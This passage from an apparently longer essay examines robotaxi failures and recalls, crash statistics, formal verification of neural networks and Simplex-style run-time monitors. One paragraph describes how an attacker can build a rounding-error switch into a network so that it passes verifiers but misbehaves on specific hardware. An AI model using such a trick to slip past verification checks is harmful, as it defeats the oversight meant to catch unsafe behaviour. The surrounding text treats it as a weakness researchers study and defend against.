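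Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Austin's 24 violations came to about five per month of school. April to early November includes about four and a half months of school, so at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 22 more. By the exposure formula, no citations in that time supports a rate below 3/4.5, or about 0.7 per school month. The statement is the company's own, and a violation is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. If Waymo's statement is complete, the problem has shrunk considerably, but the improvement came about four months after the repair that was supposed to end it. The record does not show which later change was responsible.

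### Floods and freeways

In spring 2026 Waymo responded to two other failures by first restricting where and when its cars could drive. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car on a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April. The car detected the water and slowed but did not stop. That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing one.

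Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of freeway failures. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had identified the causes and changed the software. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resuming freeway service on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

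The April measures did not prevent a closely related failure a month later. The clusters of five and seven are typical of systematic failures.

Waymo does not state in these reports which parts of its software are trained networks, so the causes can be separated only roughly.

| Failure | What went wrong | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions triggered an old rule | Prediction and rule together |
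| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote assistant gave the wrong answer | Human error, after uncertain recognition |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car detected water but only slowed | Decision |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Recognition |
| Bay Area works, May 2026 | Cars drove between cones | Recognition, priorities or both |

Driverless cars usually rely on networks for recognition and often for prediction, but only the Phoenix failures look like a clear case of a network missing something. More training pictures of school buses would not have corrected the rule about priority vehicles. Koopman speculates that Waymo's troubles began with a move to end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the path from sensors to steering. Waymo describes a separate feature for priority vehicles, which suggests that at least some decisions remained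 outside such a network.

Unlike patching, restricting operation can protect people before anyone understands the cause of a failure. A restriction narrows the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Military engineers in 1962 ranked avoiding a hazard above adding safeguards against it. But a restriction helps only if the operator can tell in advance where the dangerous conditions will occur. Weather forecasts and maps made this possible for floods and freeways.

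School buses are fairly predictable too. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. on school days. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had done so and whether it would file a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it considered its recent software fixes sufficient. Koopman argued that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it could prove that the repair worked. He suggested avoiding known routes and stops, and pointed out that the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

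Granting the district's request would have closed the service for more than eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Avoiding bus stops at the scheduled times would have disrupted the service much less. After the January violations, Waymo's confidence in the software alone is hard to defend.

### Waymo's crash record

The same cars crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars have had and the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. These are the results through June 2026, with some of the counts worked out from the published percentages:

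| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They also give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. For Waymo, they count every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations.

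The difference between three serious crashes and the 58 expected of human drivers is too large to be chance, even though three is a small number. Three would be an unsurprising result if fleets like this one averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over the same distance. That range corresponds to a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent, but it does not include uncertainty in the human figure.

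The benchmark involves some judgement. Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction also varies by city. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the reductions are 90 and 65 percent because the human rates differ so much. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports for its own crashes too, and leaves a crash out of the count if it cannot get the report in time. None of these choices seems to have a large enough effect to reverse the result.

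Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo accepts that it has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found some indirect evidence by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles account for little of the difference.

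The record does not yet show whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than other traffic. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), an essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026. That is one death per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 per 100 million for American traffic as a whole. By Kalra and Paddock's method, Waymo would need to drive about 570 million miles with only two deaths to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

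Koopman mainly criticizes Waymo for pooling the miles driven by all its software releases, including more than 100 million miles from before the release that began passing school buses. Waymo replies that recent releases account for a growing share of the total, and that splitting it would leave too little data for useful comparisons. Both points are correct. The total measures the fleet's past performance, and is weaker evidence about an update installed last week. The published rates also exclude freeways, so they provide no evidence about driving in freeway construction zones.

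We can't tell from the record how much of Waymo's low crash rate comes from patching. The cars have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted, and the company also tests each release before it goes on the road. Patching may have helped a great deal, or most of the benefit may have been there from the start, and the data fit both equally well.

### Why "safer than the average driver" is a different claim

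A comparison with human drivers counts all of a fleet's crashes. An integrity level limits how often one safety function, such as staying stopped for a school bus, may fail dangerously, whether or not anyone is hurt. None of the school-bus violations Waymo linked to its recall led to a collision, so the crash figures do not include them.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two measures can be. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. NHTSA's estimates for the whole company, 2 million miles a week and 2,000 cars, imply about 1,000 miles per car per week. From mid-August to mid-January the Austin cars would then have driven about 4.2 million miles, or 168,000 hours at 25 miles an hour. Twenty-four violations in that time is a rate of

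24 / 168,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is more than ten times the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows at level 1, its lowest level. Across its whole history, Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would fall within level 2. Neither figure is a formal assessment, and meeting a level also requires evidence of rigorous development. But the same fleet can have a very low rate of serious-injury crashes while a particular function fails far more often than the standard allows.

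It can even do worse than people at that function. Koopman compares 24 violations by 200 Waymo cars, or 12 percent, with his estimate of about 1 percent for human-driven cars in Austin. This exaggerates the gap because robotaxis spend much more time on the road. An average American vehicle covers about 210 miles a week, so Waymo's rate per mile is two or three times the human rate, or about five times if the human violations cover a full school year. Austin's police also reported that about 98 percent of drivers ticketed in the autumn did not receive another ticket. A software repair that works could correct every car at once, whereas a fine corrects only one driver.

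Koopman proposes a stricter test, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. This test is more useful than an average for finding faults like these, but harder to apply. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. A crash rate cannot show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby.

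The average still matters, because it measures harm that people have avoided. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a good argument for allowing an imperfect system on the road, but it does not excuse leaving a known fault in place. Waymo makes its claim that the cars are "safe enough" in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that it prepares before release. It says its crash results are not meant to establish whether the cars meet that standard.

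### Rare cases and remote assistants

In a later essay, Koopman starts from the heavy tail of rare situations and argues that companies already depend on people to handle them. Many of these situations combine familiar things. At a stop sign on a post, a driver stops, checks and goes, but when a construction worker is holding the same sign, the driver waits until the worker turns it around. A stop sign on the side of a school bus also means wait. Austin's transport director said the Waymo cars treated the buses like stop signs, which is the mistake one would expect from a system that has learned the sign without its context.

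Koopman doubts that more training will reliably correct such mistakes. He cites the failed attempt to help Waymo's cars in Austin, and suspects that bad behaviour is hard to remove from an end-to-end network because developers cannot easily tell which data would change it. In the meantime, cars can ask a remote assistant. For this to be safe, he argues, four things have to go right:

- The car has to know when it needs help, although networks are often confident about inputs they have never seen.
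- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean knowing what happened before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because a car that asks for help usually has no way to check the answer.

On 12 January the car asked for help and waited, but the answer was wrong. Better training of the network could have removed the need to ask, whereas better screens or training for the assistants, or a second opinion, might have corrected the answer. If cars asked about one school bus in ten and assistants were wrong one time in a hundred, the assistants would cause one violation in every thousand encounters, however well the cars handled the other buses.

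Waymo says its assistants provide extra information in difficult or unusual situations, and that an independent audit found the programme follows industry best practice. Koopman considers the assistants an essential part of the safety system, and the January incident supports his view. He also asks whether companies have enough of them for when many cars need help at once, such as during a power cut. A company can hire more assistants, but making them independent of one another will be harder if they all see the same camera view and answer the same badly worded question.

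### Learning from other companies' failures

Bauranov is more concerned with how often the same robotaxi failures recur than with whether robotaxis fail. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet because its software had not detected her underneath. Eight months later, a Waymo car hooked a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier into five parked vehicles. The harm was very different, but both cars kept moving after an impact when they should have stopped.

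In aviation, one operator's accident can change the whole industry. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that ice had disabled its speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions, and pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls. When the FAA identifies an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring every affected operator to correct the condition by a deadline.

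Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA a similar power over driverless cars. A directive would describe the dangerous behaviour, such as moving off after hitting someone, without prescribing a software design. Every operator would have to test for the behaviour, correct it and demonstrate the result. He also proposes a shared classification of incidents, independent analysis of the serious ones and wider reporting of near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system since 1976. Current federal reporting rules for driverless cars cover crashes, which helps explain why NHTSA learned about the Atlanta school bus from the media.

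The proposal is practical because there are few operators and their cars record what happened in detail. Its immediate effect might be limited, since Waymo accounts for more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides and the school-bus failures recurred within one company. NHTSA also lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Requiring operators to demonstrate a correction may therefore matter more than having them share lessons. Under the proposal, Waymo would have had to show the agency results from many buses and streets, with remote assistants included in the tests, before its cars returned to school routes.

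Bauranov aims for "zero repeats", which would eliminate failures that robotaxis have already had. If much of the risk comes from many different failures that are each rare, this will reduce the remaining risk only slowly. Fixing failures in service is easier in aviation, where airworthiness directives apply to aircraft whose manufacturers had to analyse foreseeable catastrophic failures before the aircraft carried passengers.

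## Can formal verification prove a network safe?

Testing shows how a network handles the inputs that were tested. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has thought of. If engineers could prove the right properties of a pedestrian detector before a car went on sale, they would have evidence about failures that have not happened yet.

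For a network f, the problem has this form:

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set S

X contains the inputs the proof covers, and S contains the safe outputs. For a braking network, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most 1 percent in each pixel value, and S might contain every score high enough to make the car brake. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

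### How a verifier works

Most verifiers handle networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero, an operation called ReLU, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds together:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the output is safe as long as y stays below 1.5.

An exact method can check each combination of on and off neurons separately. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. If only the first neuron is on, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, y is again at most 1. In the remaining cases y is 0. The property therefore holds, but the number of cases doubles with every neuron, so checking them all is infeasible for a large network.

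*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to skip most of these cases. Its program searches for a counterexample, an input in X with an unsafe output, by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. At first it lets some neurons break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. If the program exhausts the cases without finding a counterexample, none exists. The paper also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

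Bound propagation is quicker but less exact. The verifier calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron has the same range, so y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y stays below 1.5, because the calculation treats the neurons separately, although they can never both output 1.

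Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into parts and recalculating the bounds for each. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ gives the same bound, and together the two cases prove the true bound of 1. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any part whose bounds are still too loose until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

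The best current tools need fewer splits because they use sloping lines instead of fixed ranges. When a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applied to both neurons, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier reaches the true bound without splitting. This rarely happens in real networks, so the tools combine these lines with branch and bound.

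### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had a table of the best manoeuvre for each situation, but it took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

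The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and slow | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in a similar situation | Counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks | 23 hours |
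| With large vertical separation, after "weak left", only "clear" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network checked | 11 hours |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 counterexamples acceptable. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes kept advising a turn when the other aircraft was far away. For these counterexamples, the property needed changing rather than the networks.

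Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares them. The competition includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each with a 116-second limit. In 2026 three tools answered all of them, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered many in about two seconds each.

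The field is also growing. Eight teams took part in the 2025 contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven in 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN resolved 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 numbers in the picture.

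A faster tool still cannot prove a property that is false. In another set of 45 questions, about networks that recognise German road signs, the winner found counterexamples for 36, and no tool proved the property for any of the 45.

### How much accuracy can developers prove?

For image classifiers, the usual property to verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves it would still classify correctly after any allowed change. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained to be easy to verify. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255.

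| Test pictures | Allowed change to each value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

These are among the best results of their kind. Networks that don't have to be verified classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Making a network verifiable therefore lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and that accuracy also matters for safety.

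A single proof can cover far more cases than any test could. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up or down by up to two steps, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions for the proof to cover. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size, and a proof about the altered versions of one photograph gives no guarantee for a new photograph that isn't among them. The 66 percent was measured on a test set, and it applies to new pictures only if they resemble the ones in that set.

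Randomised smoothing gives a different sort of guarantee. Developers add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each, and take the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer appears with probability p, where p is above one half. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

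R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The formula works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. At worst, a shift of distance r reduces the probability of the leading answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R.

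The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. But developers have to estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, they can say with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99993. Reducing the chance of error to one in a billion takes only about three times as many samples. Doing this on the road would be harder, because a camera taking 30 pictures a second would require three million runs of the network per second.

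On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49 percent accuracy for R = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71 percent in 2022 by first removing the noise with a separate image-generating network. R = 0.5 is a small distance. If the change is spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 numbers, each number can change by 0.0013, or about a third of one step on the 255-step scale. Mud on the lens or a different coat on the pedestrian changes the picture far more.

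### What a proof leaves open

Local robustness is a convenient property because it can be specified without defining a pedestrian. It only requires the network to give the same answer for a picture and for slightly altered versions of it, even if that answer is wrong. If a network fails to recognise a wheelchair user, a verifier may be able to prove that it also fails on every slightly altered version of the picture. Robustness is evidence of safety only if someone has labelled the original correctly, and people can label only the pictures they have.

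Researchers have tried to state more useful properties by attaching a second network, which generates pictures, to the network under test. In one of the 2026 problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly over a range of these five numbers. The winner answered 20 of the 21 questions, 8 with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. Such properties come closer to what a driver needs, but the proofs cover only scenes the generator can draw.

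The proof also has to apply to the computer in the car. Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, whereas chips round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example: in common double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, because the chip loses the 1 when it rounds the first sum. The answer is 1 if the order is 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

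An attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's calculations but badly on a particular chip. Szász and colleagues defeated every verifier they tested this way. Five years earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had used rounding differences to find images that broke verified guarantees. Accidental rounding differences are less worrying because they matter mainly when an output is very close to the limit, and a safety margin can allow for them. A manufacturer can also fix the order of operations or use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known bounds.

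Verifiers contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one. A false claim of proof can go unnoticed, because the organisers generally reject such a claim only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tenth-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about a newer type of image network, while the winner proved 123. The tenth-placed tool may well be right, but the competition did not require it to supply proofs that others could check.

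Finally, a proof applies to one set of weights, so every retraining requires a new one. This is only a minor inconvenience for small networks. Developers could patch an ACAS Xu network and check all 186 questions again within six hours, which is an advantage over road testing, where the count of failure-free hours would start again from zero. Repeating the proofs is a bigger problem for image networks. Of 10,000 questions about one CIFAR-10 network, 1,433 remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. Those attempts alone used almost 17 days of computing time, and the developers would have to repeat them after each patch.

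### Proofs about the whole control loop

A correct output is useful only if it leads to a safe result. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice that the ACAS Xu networks give, but left open whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Proving that would require also modeling how the aircraft move.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, do this for a car driving in a straight line towards an obstacle. The car is at position p with speed v, and the obstacle is at o. It can brake with deceleration B or accelerate at rate A, and it chooses at least once every T seconds. An unknown disturbance changes its acceleration by up to d. The car can stop in time if

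o − p > v² / (2(B − d))

The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop before the obstacle after T seconds of the strongest possible acceleration. For example, let v be 10 metres per second, B = 8, A = 2, d = 1 and T = 0.5. If the car brakes now, it needs up to 7.1 metres to stop. If it accelerates first, it could travel 5.4 metres and then need another 9.4 to stop, so the controller may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 14.8 metres away. Whichever choice the controller makes, a car that can stop in time at the start of a step can still do so at the end, so it never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

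The result extends to learned controllers. A network may choose among the actions that the proof permits, and the car stays safe as long as the equations describe it accurately. On ice the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, so stopping would take at least 16.7 metres. The guarantee would no longer hold, so Fulton and Platzer add a run-time check that the car is moving as the equations predict.

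The proof also assumes that the obstacle's position is correct. In a real car, the pedestrian detector supplies that position, so the proof shows only that the car will stop for every pedestrian the detector locates correctly.

Other researchers verify the learned controller and the physics together. One of the 2026 competition's problems asks whether a network can keep a small drone stable. The verifier checks that a quantity resembling energy falls at every step, which means that the drone settles down. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. But to keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small trained network, so the proofs apply to that approximation. Another set of problems covers the entire range of states for controllers with two to six inputs and at most a few thousand weights.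 These sizes are realistic for a controller but far too small for a network that processes images.

### A statistical guarantee

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot deliver the guarantees that critical systems need. One reason was that they thought verifiers were unlikely to scale to networks with millions of neurons. The VGG-16 results have weakened that argument, at least for small changes to an image. Their other reason still holds, which is that failures of a trained network are so easy to find that nobody can expect a perfect network.

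They propose to prove a limit on how often the network fails. Let O(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use. The failure rate is then

G = the sum of O(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

Bensalem and colleagues would first improve the network by testing and verification until it stops getting better, then estimate its failure rate. This is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so it connects directly to an integrity level. Training may be unable to remove part of it, because people sometimes disagree about the right answer. Bensalem and colleagues would also simulate the whole system and use formal rules to work out what the network's failure rate implies for the system's.

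The weakness of this approach is O. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day, 1 percent at dusk and half of wheelchair users at dusk. If these groups make up 90, 9.9 and 0.1 percent of encounters, G is 0.24 percent. On a route past a hospital, the shares might be 90, 8 and 2 percent, and G for the same network would be 1.2 percent, five times as high. Supporting a low failure rate also takes as many failure-free encounters as the exposure formula requires, drawn from the conditions the car will meet. Bensalem and colleagues' method would make the claim more precise and easier to use in a system-level argument, but it would not remove the need for that evidence.

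### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that others can check, showing either that the system meets the specification in that world model or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

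Fulton and Platzer's braking car is a small example. The equations of motion are the world model, "the car stays behind the obstacle" is the specification, and a theorem prover is the verifier. Dalrymple and his co-authors have much more ambitious uses in mind, including systems more capable than people, where a failure could be catastrophic and testing might come too late.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as well as those symbols match it. Physics has good equations for a braking car, but nobody has equations that predict what a new molecule will do in a human body or how people will react to advice. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

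Supporters can reply that a world model only has to set limits that reality stays within, as the disturbance d does for the car, rather than predict exactly what will happen. This is a good answer where engineers know the limits, but elsewhere a cautious model may rule out most useful behaviour. Suppose the model assumes that a person could step out from behind any parked van, five metres ahead of the car. With a reaction time of half a second and the same brakes, a car that must provably stop in time can't drive past a van at more than about 20 kilometres an hour. That may be the right speed outside a school, but few people would accept it on every street with parked cars.

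Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up. It funds mathematics, software tools and trials in fields such as energy. Energy is a sensible place to begin because a power grid has known physics and limits that engineers can write down. The 2026 competition included networks that predict how to run a grid, and the winner answered 68 of 69 questions about whether the predictions stay close enough to the physical limits. Such proofs make the narrow version of the programme credible, but they provide little support for extending it to a general-purpose model that talks to the public, because nobody has a comparable world model or specification for one.

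### What AI-written proofs could change

Proofs used to require scarce experts. Fulton and Platzer note that no algorithm can decide every question about systems that combine software and physics, so people have to write parts of these proofs by hand. Language models can now do much of this work. In 2025, on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code that passed a machine check for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Models can also build the verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, within 3 percent of the winner's score.

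A separate program can check an AI-written proof, so nobody has to take it on trust. For the two-neuron network, take the case in which x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and suppose that some input gives y ≥ 1.5. The certificate is a short list of facts: y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. Together they give y ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, however long the verifier took to find the right facts. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this type and proved it sound. If the competition required such certificates, as its organisers hope it eventually will, a false proof caused by a bug in a verifier would no longer go unnoticed.

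AI could therefore remove or reduce several of the obstacles. Checked certificates guard against faulty verifiers. Proofs that take less work to produce make it more practical to verify a network again after every patch, and to reason about the exact arithmetic of a particular chip, provided the manufacturer fixes the order of operations. Better algorithms may also let verifiers handle a wider range of networks and changes, although some true properties may have no proof short enough to be practical.

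It is also hard to specify what to prove. The programming benchmark supplied the specifications, but a braking system has none for the people it must recognise. A language model could propose one, along with a world model of the street, but a proof checker cannot establish whether either matches reality. People would have to validate both against real streets, which would again depend on someone thinking of the wheelchair user at dusk. Even with a correct specification, no prover, human or artificial, could verify a detector that fails to recognise her.

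## Can a run-time monitor make up for an unproven network?

A detector that nobody can verify may still be safe to use if something else prevents harm when the detector is wrong. A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks a system while it runs and triggers a safe response when the system breaks a stated condition. Developers can combine an unproven network with a monitor and a backup that are simple enough to verify, and base the safety claim on those parts instead of on the network.

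### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well but may be too complex to verify.
- A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe if it takes over anywhere within a known set of states.
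- A switch checks the system's state many times a second and gives control to the backup while the system is still within that set.

The switch only has to check that the backup could still keep the system safe if the advanced controller did the worst thing possible until the next check. It does not have to detect whether the advanced controller has made a mistake. In a dissertation on the design, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

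Simplex was originally a way to change software safely. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to update a control system while it is running. This makes it attractive for incremental patching, because if the backup and the switch keep the car safe whatever the network does, developers can retrain the network every week without invalidating the safety evidence.

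### When the backup has to take over

Suppose a network drives a car and the backup can only brake in a straight line. The switch needs the same kind of limit as Fulton and Platzer's braking car. Again, v is the car's speed, B its braking deceleration and A its strongest acceleration, but T is now the time between measuring the gap to an obstacle and braking at full force. The switch has to act once the gap shrinks to

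vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the last is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with T = 0.3 seconds, A = 2 and B = 6 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.1 metres before braking and 35.4 while braking, so the switching distance is 41.5 metres.

| Conditions | Switching distance |
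|---|---|
| As above | 41.5 m |
| Delay of 0.6 seconds | 49.8 m |
| Wet road, B = 4 | 59.1 m |
| 30 metres per second (108 km/h) | 87.1 m |

If the designers forgot the delay and switched at the braking distance of 33.3 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 36 kilometres an hour. Switching too early also causes trouble. A driver who keeps two seconds behind another car at this speed is 40 metres back, so a monitor that treated the car ahead as a fixed obstacle would brake in ordinary traffic. The designers could allow for the other car's stopping distance. If that car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least another 25 metres, so the switch can wait until the gap is 16.5 metres. But the guarantee then fails if the car ahead stops more abruptly, for example by hitting a lorry.

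### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design into requirements. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote F3269 mainly for drones. The standard covers any "complex function", including a neural network, whose developers did not follow accepted aerospace practice. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data for errors and inconsistencies before the monitor uses the data.

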